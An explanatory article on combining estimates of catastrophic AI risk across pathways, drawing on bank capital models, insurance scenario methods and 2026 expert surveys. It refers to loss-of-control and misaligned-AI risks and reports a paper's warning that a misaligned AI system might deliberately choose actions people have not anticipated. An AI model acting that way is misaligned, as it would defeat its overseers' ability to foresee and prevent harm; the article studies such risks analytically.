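### Bounds when nobody knows the dependence

An analyst who cannot justify a particular copula can calculate the lowest and highest totals that the separate distributions allow. *Model uncertainty and VaR aggregation* (Embrechts, Puccetti and Rüschendorf, 2013) introduced an algorithm that estimates these limits for large numbers of dissimilar risks. VaR, or value-at-risk, is the banks' term for a percentile of loss, such as the once-in-1,000-years loss.

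To find the highest value, the algorithm takes the worst part of each distribution, such as the worst 0.1% of years, and splits it into equally likely outcomes. It lists each risk's outcomes in a column and rearranges the columns one at a time, so that the largest outcome of one risk falls beside the smallest total of the others, which evens out the row totals. When it can make no further improvement, the smallest row total is its estimate of the highest possible percentile.

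Suppose that in its worst 0.1% of years, each AI pathway kills 10,000, 20,000 or 60,000 people, with equal probability. The table shows two ways to combine the three pathways, in thousands of deaths.

| Equally likely case | Ranks match | Total | Ranks staggered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 + 10 + 10 | 30 | 10 + 20 + 60 | 90 |
| Second | 20 + 20 + 20 | 60 | 20 + 60 + 10 | 90 |
| Third | 60 + 60 + 60 | 180 | 60 + 10 + 20 | 90 |

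If the ranks match, the total in these years is at least 30,000 deaths, the sum of the three separate percentiles. If the ranks are staggered, it is at least 90,000. Staggering therefore gives a higher percentile than having every pathway at its worst in the same years, which concentrates the harm in a few years and leaves less for the others.

*Bounds on total economic capital* (Aas and Puccetti, 2014) applied the algorithm to DNB, Norway's largest bank. DNB combined credit, market, operational and business risk with two kinds of risk from its life insurance company. The bank wanted a very high credit rating, so it used the loss it would exceed in only 0.03% of years, or about once in 3,300 years.

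| Assumption about dependence | Total loss, billion Norwegian kroner |
|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 62 |
| Independent | 66 |
| t copula with six degrees of freedom, DNB's choice | 78 |
| Sum of the six separate figures | 94 |
| Highest possible | 106 |

The estimates for the six risks are the same in every row, but the highest total is 70% above the lowest and 13% above the simple sum. DNB had no joint data to help it choose between copulas, so it relied on expert opinion.

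The lowest possible total is barely above 61.9 billion, the figure for credit risk alone. One large risk sets a minimum for the total, whatever is assumed about dependence. If loss of control dominated the worst AI disasters to the same extent, improving the estimate of that risk might be more useful than studying its links to the other pathways.

The highest value depends only on the tails, so showing that two risks are uncorrelated in normal years does not reduce it. It can fall considerably given evidence about how particular groups of risks behave together. For example, an AI company that could show that its biological and cyber safeguards fail for different reasons might be able to rule out some of the worst combinations.

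The calculation has practical limits. DNB's model could produce 2.5 million simulated years for some of its risks, but only 750 fell in the part of the tail that the algorithm needed. Hofert, Memartoluie and colleagues (2015) identified numerical problems in related methods for identical risks and developed an improved version of the algorithm. For AI, a larger problem is that the bounds assume each pathway's own distribution is correct. They also describe how bad a year could be, not the probability that at least one disaster occurs.

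### Dividing the worst years among the pathways

Expected shortfall is the average loss in years when losses exceed a given percentile, so unlike the percentile, it reflects how large those losses are. In the example with three tail outcomes, expected shortfall is 90,000 deaths whether or not the ranks match, while the percentile is 30,000 in one case and 90,000 in the other. The expected shortfall of a total also never exceeds the sum of the expected shortfalls of its parts.

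Analysts can divide it exactly among the contributors. They find the worst years for the total and calculate each contributor's average loss in those years:

contribution of pathway i = average(Xᵢ in years when the total is among the worst 0.1%).

The contributions add up to the expected shortfall because the losses in each year add up to that year's total.

The worked example shows how this identifies the pathway that contributes most to the tail. Suppose, for simplicity, that every disaster kills 100, 10,000 or 1,000,000 people and that no two happen in the same year. In a million years, 301 disasters would each kill a million people and 899 would each kill 10,000. The worst 1,000 years would include all 301 of the million-death disasters and 699 of the 10,000-death ones. The analyst divides those 699 among the pathways in proportion to their frequency.

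| | Biological misuse | Cyber misuse | Loss of control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the worst 1,000 years | 41% | 23% | 36% | 100% |
| Average deaths per year in those years | 103,000 | 3,000 | 202,000 | 308,000 |
| Share of expected shortfall | 33% | 1% | 65% | 100% |

Cyber misuse causes almost a quarter of the worst years but only about 1% of the deaths in them. A share of expected shortfall, unlike a tail share, also depends on how many people each disaster kills.

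This method is useful for joint events because each pathway contributes only the deaths it caused. But it provides no rule for assigning deaths caused by both pathways, such as those from a pathogen released by a misaligned AI system, or for dividing the extra deaths that occur because a cyberattack has closed hospitals during a pandemic.

Expected shortfall also depends heavily on guesses about the most extreme events. If a tenth of the largest loss-of-control disasters killed 100 million people instead of one million, the once-in-1,000-years figure would stay at 10,000 deaths, but expected shortfall would rise from 308,000 to about 2.3 million. Loss of control would account for 95% of that total. An analyst should show each risk's share of expected shortfall under several assumptions about the worst events.

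### The boundary between credit and operational losses

If a criminal uses forged documents to get a loan and never repays it, the bank has suffered both a fraud, which is an operational loss, and a default, which is a credit loss. If both models included it, the bank would have to hold capital against the same loss twice.

Basel II set fixed rules for losses that fit two risk categories. Types of operational loss that banks had historically recorded in their credit databases stayed in the credit calculation and did not count towards operational capital. Banks still had to record large losses of this kind in their operational databases, flagged as already covered by credit capital. Losses that were both operational and market losses, such as a trader's loss on an unauthorised bet on share prices, counted as operational.

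The rule classifies losses to stay consistent with existing models rather than by their true cause. A loss from a forged loan application might seem more like fraud than a credit problem, but the credit models already used data that included such losses, so moving them would have required changing those models. The flag kept the information that managers needed to prevent fraud.

AI analysts could adopt the same arrangement for scenarios that mix pathways. For example, they could count a pathogen released by a misaligned system towards the total only under loss of control, while the biological team kept it on its own list with a flag. The team could then include it when estimating how many disasters better screening of DNA orders would prevent.

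A rule that assigns each overlapping scenario to one curve works only if that curve includes the scenario. Banks' records of bad loans already included many frauds, but a loss-of-control team might accept responsibility for engineered pathogens and then fail to model them. The pathogens would then be left out of the combined curve instead of being counted twice. Someone would need to check that every flagged scenario has a frequency on exactly one curve.

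Losses that share a cause within one category require a different rule. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision suggested that banks could merge strongly dependent losses into a single data point. Under this approach, a criminal group's attacks on a hundred hospitals with one AI tool would probably count as one event.

### Why regulators withdrew the models

The Basel Committee proposed abolishing the advanced measurement approach in 2016 and did so in its final reforms of December 2017. It had concluded that the models were too complex and that banks' methods varied too much to compare their results. This had weakened confidence in the banks' reported capital. In the Journal of Operational Risk, Jimi Hinchliffe discussed the reasons for the approach's "pending demise" and whether it might return.

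Two banks with the same losses could reach different totals because one used more scenarios, divided its losses into fewer categories or chose a different copula. This variation had been visible for years. At DNB, changing only the assumed dependence between risks could move the total by tens of billions of kroner. Banks also had a financial reason to prefer assumptions that lowered their capital requirements, and nobody could check those assumptions against experience because the models estimated losses expected only once in 1,000 years.

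The replacement is a formula. It starts with a measure of the bank's size based on its income and expenses, and takes 12% of the first €1 billion, 15% of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of anything above that. For larger banks, it then multiplies the result by a factor based on average losses over the past ten years:

multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (15 × average yearly losses / size component)^0.8).

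For a bank with a size measure of €2 billion, the size component is €270 million. If the bank has lost €18 million per year on average, the multiplier is 1 and it needs €270 million of capital. If it has lost twice as much, it needs about €335 million. If it has lost nothing, it needs about €146 million. National regulators can set the multiplier to 1 for every bank, so that past losses don't affect the capital requirement.

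Supervisors can check this calculation easily, and two banks with the same accounts and losses get the same answer. But the formula has no scenarios, no copula and no estimate of how the worst losses might happen, so it cannot show which risk contributes most to the tail. Banks can still use models for that purpose in their own risk management.

A similar formula for AI companies might use the number of users and past incidents. It would be hard to manipulate, but it would treat the absence of past disasters as evidence of safety, which makes little sense when a new model may have abilities that no earlier model had. The banks' experience is a stronger argument against letting a company's own combined curve set its legal obligations than against drawing the curve. If regulators wanted to use such curves as a test, they would need to prescribe the same scenarios, categories and treatment of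 dependence for every company.

### Scenarios that nobody has listed

Insurers also combine the frequency and size of losses, and *Dark Speculation* applies their method to AI. The paper treats total risk as the sum of the risks from catastrophes people have observed, those they have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined.

The paper proposes a process for moving scenarios out of the unimagined group. One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, including who acts, what happens at each step and where someone could have stopped it. A separate group of insurance specialists estimates the catastrophe's probability and the losses it would cause. The first team then writes another story. The US government already does part of this for terrorism. For example, it has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a fictional radioactive car bomb in Atlanta.

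Separating the scenario writers from the specialists is meant to prevent a vivid story from seeming likely just because it is vivid. This works only if the specialists are more sceptical than the writers. If they share the writers' fears, one exaggerated scenario could push the estimated total over a regulator's limit.

The paper also calculates how much risk an analyst misses by relying on past events. If imagined catastrophes happen with frequency λ and cause an average loss of ξ, and the analyst would have thought of a proportion π of this risk anyway, the analyst's expected loss is too low by (1 − π)λξ. Suppose AI disasters happen once in 1,000 years and kill 100,000 people on average, which is 100 deaths per year. An analyst who would have thought of 30% of that risk underestimates expected deaths by 70 per year. This assumes that the specialists' estimates are right, and for AI there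 are no past disasters to test them against. Banks could partly check their scenarios against their loss records, and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision found that the two implied roughly the same frequency of large losses.

New scenarios must not overlap with old ones, or the total will include the same danger twice. The basic model also assumes that catastrophes arrive independently. *Dark Speculation* acknowledges that a newly discovered weakness could lead to a series of attacks and that one kind of disaster could set off another, but leaves the necessary changes to the model to later work.

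The unimagined group is still in the equation for total risk, but the paper gives no way to estimate it and treats it as outside the model. The calculated total therefore tends to rise as people think of more scenarios, even if the danger stays the same. A regulator comparing this year's total with last year's would need to know how much of any increase came from new scenarios and how much from higher estimates for old ones.

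Some unimagined scenarios may also be harder to find than others. Writers tend to produce variations on stories they already know, and the paper recommends using teams with different backgrounds. It also warns that a misaligned AI system might deliberately choose actions that people have not thought of, and suggests keeping some scenarios secret from such systems. Keeping them secret would make it harder for outside experts to find gaps in the list.

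An analyst can at least report how much each new round of scenarios adds to the total. If the latest ten raised it by 30%, the list is probably far from complete. If they added almost nothing, the list may be nearly complete, or the writers may have run out of ideas.

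## Expert forecasts of AI catastrophe in total and by cause

Experts can also estimate the total risk directly, which in principle allows for scenarios that nobody has written down. Respondents to one large survey published in 2026 estimated the chance of a disaster from AI as a whole, while respondents to another large survey that year considered 24 AI risks one at a time.

### Forecasts of the total

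The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), for example, surveyed 277 experts (63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

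In the ninth survey, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, participants estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports median estimates of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Assuming such an event happens, experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031 and a one-in-two chance that it happens by 2035.

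The institute also asked about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which today would be more than 800 million people. It asked for one forecast if AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant and another if it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table gives the experts' median forecasts for an AI-related catastrophe.

| By | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress | Ratio |
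|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The pace of AI progress matters much less for ordinary cybercrime. The median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion in losses to the FBI in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion, about 52% more, if it is rapid. If these forecasts are right, uncertainty about AI progress, which all three pathways share, affects the tail far more than everyday losses.

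Forecasters broadly agreed that rapid AI progress would be more dangerous because society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. If so, the two ends of the curve are connected, because a disaster that kills 1,000 people might reduce the chance of one that kills a billion.

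### Why two forecasts do not make a curve

Both questions have a forecast for 2050. At a constant rate, a 62% chance by 2050 is about one event every 25 years, and a 5% chance is about one every 480 years. If both points were plotted on one graph with logarithmic scales, a straight line between them would put the chance of an AI disaster with at least a million deaths by 2050 at about 15%.

But nobody on the panel gave that forecast. An F-N curve never rises, so the two points only place the chance between 5% and 62%. They don't show whether most disasters above the first threshold would kill a few hundred people or millions.

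The points are also rough. The first forecast covers all rates of AI progress, while the second assumes rapid progress. With the slow-progress forecast, the lower limit at a million deaths would be 1% instead of 5%. The first forecast also includes events that cause a $100 billion loss but kill nobody, so the chance of at least 50 deaths could be well below 62%. The second covers deaths over five years, which could come from several disasters that an F-N curve would show separately.

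"AI-driven" also covers more than biological misuse, cyber misuse and loss of control. An aircraft crash caused by faulty AI software could count, although no one intended harm and no system escaped control. For the smaller event, forecasters most often expected the cause to be errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. The order could be quite different in the tail.

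Another problem is that analysts can add averages across pathways, but generally not medians. The two can differ widely when experts disagree. If five experts gave 1%, 2%, 10%, 30% and 60%, the median would be 10% but the average about 21%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

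### How much of the total belongs to AI

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about catastrophes from any cause that kill more than 10% of humanity. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 15%, compared with 10% for an AI-related catastrophe. The institute divided each person's AI forecast by their forecast for all causes. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress.

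It is better to calculate AI's share of the total risk for each expert and then take the median than to divide the median AI forecast by the median forecast for all causes. Suppose three experts put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI at 1%, 4% and 10%, and the chance of one from any cause at 10%, 5% and 12%. The medians are 4% and 10%, so dividing them gives AI 40% of the risk. But the shares calculated for each expert are 10%, 80% and 83%, with a median of 80%.

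Experts disagreed about what AI's share of catastrophic risk means. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without AI is hard to imagine. Others considered the main non-AI risks substantial in their own right.

Much of this disagreement could be about which catastrophes to attribute to AI rather than how much danger there is. For example, two experts might agree that 15 out of 100 possible futures contain a catastrophe. In five of them, it would not have happened without AI. In another five, armies use AI in a war that would have been just as deadly without it. In the last five, AI plays no part. AI's share is 33% if an expert counts only the first group and 67% if the expert counts the first two. The institute's summary calls the catastrophe both "AI-related" and "directly caused by AI", which could lead to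 different answers.

This is the same overlap problem that affects the three pathways, except that the overlap is between AI and all other causes of catastrophe. For a decision about AI, the most useful figure is how much more often catastrophes happen because AI exists, which cannot be worked out from AI's share of all catastrophic risk. In the example, that figure is five futures in 100, and it would be lower if AI also prevented some catastrophes, for instance by speeding up vaccine development.

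### Twenty-four risks, one at a time

The other survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked about separate causes. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland led the study, which ran three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. Of the 272 experts from 37 countries who began the study, 214 completed every round.

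Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 to 163 per risk. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would take no further measures specific to AI, and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

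"Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or harm to society on a similar scale, such as the global collapse of democracy. Without new measures, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. With new measures, they still gave every risk at least a 5% chance. The table shows the average forecasts for five of the risks.

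| Risk | Without new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |

Asking experts to spread points over several levels of harm produces something closer to a frequency-severity curve than LEAP's two questions do. If an expert gives a risk 5 points for catastrophic harm and 15 for the level below, they put the chance of harm at either level at 20%. An analyst could use the published data to draw a rough curve for each risk.

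However, the categories do not match the three pathways. Biological and cyber misuse both fall under "weapons and cyberattacks", while loss of control could fall under either misaligned AI or dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that a bioweapon made with AI's help could belong in two categories. Competition is better seen as a shared cause, since a race between companies could make almost every other risk worse.

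The definition of "catastrophic" also makes the figures hard to compare with LEAP's. Both surveys use a threshold of $100 billion, but the alternative threshold is 50 deaths in LEAP and a million in the MIT-led study. These thresholds equate one death with $2 billion in LEAP and $100,000 in the MIT-led study. A cyberattack that costs $150 billion and kills nobody would count as catastrophic under both definitions.

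The experts in the MIT-led study judged harm over five years, so many small losses might count as well. Americans reported almost $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025, which at that rate would exceed $100 billion over five years. An expert who added up ordinary frauds, which would not appear on an F-N curve, would give a far higher probability than one who imagined a single disaster.

Press coverage tends to omit these details. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) gives a one in five chance that AI will acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do mass harm "that could kill millions". The figure in the study Axios reports on also includes financial and social harm, so the chance of millions of deaths could be much lower.

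Neil Thompson, one of the study's leaders, told the University of Queensland (2026) that risks this large would be considered intolerable in nuclear power and aviation. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% per year, which is 200 times the American threshold of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. The comparison is fair for a disaster that kills a million people, but less fair for a financial loss, because reactor safety limits are not mainly intended to prevent financial losses.

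### Anywhere from 5% to 100%

If each of the 24 risks has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so could be anywhere from 5%, if they all cause catastrophes in the same possible futures, to 100%, if they overlap as little as possible.

All 24 risks might cause a catastrophe in the same five futures. The other 95 would then have none, so the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 5%. It can't be lower, because each risk on its own causes a catastrophe in five of the 100 futures.

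If the risks instead overlap as little as possible, the first affects futures 1 to 5, the second affects 6 to 10, and so on. The first twenty risks cover all 100 futures, and the last four share futures with them. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 100%.

If the risks are independent, each has a 95% chance of causing no catastrophe, and the chance that none does is 0.95 multiplied by itself 24 times, or about 29%. That leaves a 71% chance of at least one. In general, for risks with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ,

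highest pᵢ ≤ P(at least one) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ, or 100% if the sum is higher.

The range widens quickly as the number of risks grows:

| Number of risks, each 5% | All coincide | Independent | Least possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 14% | 15% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| 24 | 5% | 71% | 100% |

With three pathways at these probabilities, assuming independence when they actually tend not to occur together barely changes the total. With 24 pathways, a careful analyst could defend very different totals. The average number of risks that cause a catastrophe is 1.2 in every column of the last row, because averages add regardless of how the risks depend on each other.

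The upper end seems unlikely for AI because it would require almost every future to contain exactly one catastrophe, even though the risks share causes. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of turning out to be very dangerous, and each risk has a 41% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does and a 1% chance if it doesn't. The average is still 5% per risk, but the chance of at least one catastrophe falls to 29%.

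The study's actual forecasts give somewhat higher limits because several risks are above 5%. With pragmatic measures, the chance of at least one catastrophe is at least 12%, and it would be at least 81% if the risks were independent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this probability and say that the catastrophes are probably correlated. They also warn readers not to infer a high chance of at least one catastrophe from the number of risks above 10%.

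### Splitting a risk into causes

The bounds assume that every separate estimate is correct, but asking about each cause separately can change the estimates. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. They found that people usually consider an event more likely when its description lists specific possibilities. For example, people tend to judge "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" more likely than "death from an accident", although the two mean the same thing.

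Training does not remove the effect. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half of them estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others saw a list that also named appendicitis and two other conditions. The doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50%, while those with the long list gave the three added conditions and "none of the above" a total of 69%.

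In a second experiment, 52 expert physicians read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the chance of one of four outcomes: death in hospital, death within a year, survival for between one and ten years, or survival for more than ten years. Exactly one of these had to happen, but the average estimates added up to 164%.

A list of dangers can raise experts' estimates of the total risk from AI in two ways. It can remind them of dangers they had forgotten, which may make the higher total more accurate. It can also draw attention to a danger they had already considered and make it seem more likely than it is. Redelmeier and colleagues attribute the first experiment's result at least partly to memory and the second's to attention, since doctors do not forget that a patient might live for more than ten years.

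The 24 AI forecasts add up to at least 120%, which is possible because several of the risks could cause catastrophes in the same five years. The total may still be too high, because experts considered each risk separately and only people who knew about a risk rated it. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject, and that experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

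The question's format may have contributed too. An expert with 100 points and five boxes might put a few points in the last box just to avoid ruling anything out. A few very worried experts can also produce an average of 5%, for example, if one in ten gives 50% and the others give zero.

Splitting can also distort the comparison between pathways. In the first medical experiment, the estimate for gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16% when the researchers named three other diagnoses. If an analyst listed ten biological attack scenarios but only one loss-of-control scenario, biology's share of the tail might rise just because its list was longer. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail.

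Forecasts may be less inflated if the question divides the future into just "at least one AI catastrophe" and "none". When 149 medical students estimated either the chance that the heart attack patient would survive his stay in hospital or the chance that he would die there, the averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to almost 100%. It might also help to ask in how many of 1,000 possible futures a disaster happens, rather than how probable it is, because Tversky and Koehler found a weaker effect when people judged frequencies.

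### Combining existential risks

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe, meaning the permanent destruction of humanity's potential, at about one in six over the next century. This included a risk of about one in ten from misaligned AI. He presented the estimates as rough orders of magnitude. The total assumes that humanity will make serious efforts to reduce the danger, and Ord thought it would be about twice as high otherwise.

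Ord compares existential risks by how much each contributes to the total. The reference entry *Total existential risk* explains that this works if the risks differ only in probability, not severity. That is a reasonable simplification at the most severe end of a frequency-severity curve, where every outcome is about as bad as possible, but it fails at lower severities, where one disaster may kill 10,000 times as many people as another.

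Even when two catastrophes are equally bad, a risk's contribution depends on how it overlaps with the others. Take one risk of 20% and another of 10%:

| Overlap | Total | Reduction from removing the 20% risk | Reduction from removing the 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 20 points | 10 points |
| Independent | 28% | 18 points | 8 points |
| As much as possible | 20% | 10 points | 0 points |

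If the risks are independent, removing the larger one reduces the total risk 2.25 times as much as removing the smaller one, although it is only twice as large. In the last row, removing the smaller one doesn't reduce the total risk, because the larger one would cause a catastrophe in all the same futures. Ord concluded that the largest risks can deserve even more attention than their probabilities suggest.

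Adam Elga agreed, in an online discussion of his paper with Zhu and Griffiths, that such effects make very little difference if every risk is close to zero, and he noted that Ord makes the same point. For independent risks of 0.2% and 0.1%, the total is 0.2998%, almost exactly the sum. But if the two risks coincide, the total is 0.2%, a third less than the sum, even though both probabilities are small.

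*Beyond Simple Existential Risk* criticises Ord and others for treating existential risks as nearly independent hazards and dividing them into somewhat arbitrary categories. The criticism is partly fair, because a single table of risks encourages readers to think of them separately. However, Ord does discuss correlation, as well as "risk factors", which are conditions that make several catastrophes more likely without being catastrophes themselves. An analyst of AI pathways would call these shared causes.

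### Asking for both the total and the parts

Asking experts directly for the total risk is the better way to learn whether it is acceptable, because no one has to estimate overlaps between causes and the total isn't inflated by adding separately judged causes. But experts may forget some dangers, and a total doesn't show which causes to address. Asking about each cause separately helps with both problems, provided that someone also asks how often the catastrophes would happen together.

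The bounds provide a check on whether experts' total forecasts are consistent with their forecasts by cause. If experts give the three pathways chances of 6%, 5% and 4%, their total should be between 6% and 15%. A lower total would be inconsistent with those answers, and a higher one would mean that they had included other causes or made a mistake. A total of 10% would be consistent and show that they expect considerable overlap.

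The two 2026 surveys roughly fail this test if no new measures are taken. Multiplying LEAP's medians gives about a 16% chance of an AI event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031, assuming the timing forecast refers to events before 2050. In the MIT-led study, dangerous capabilities alone have a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, although the threshold for deaths is 20,000 times as high. With pragmatic measures, the highest single risk is 12%, so a total of 16% is possible only if almost all the catastrophes happen in the same futures.

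This does not prove either group wrong, because the surveys asked different people, one reports medians and the other averages, and only the MIT-led study counted harm to democracy or privacy. A better test would randomly divide one panel in two and use the same threshold, period and assumptions for everyone. One half would estimate the total first and then divide it among the pathways and their overlaps, and the other half would estimate each pathway first and then the total. Any consistent difference between the two totals would show how much the order and detail of the questions changed the forecast.
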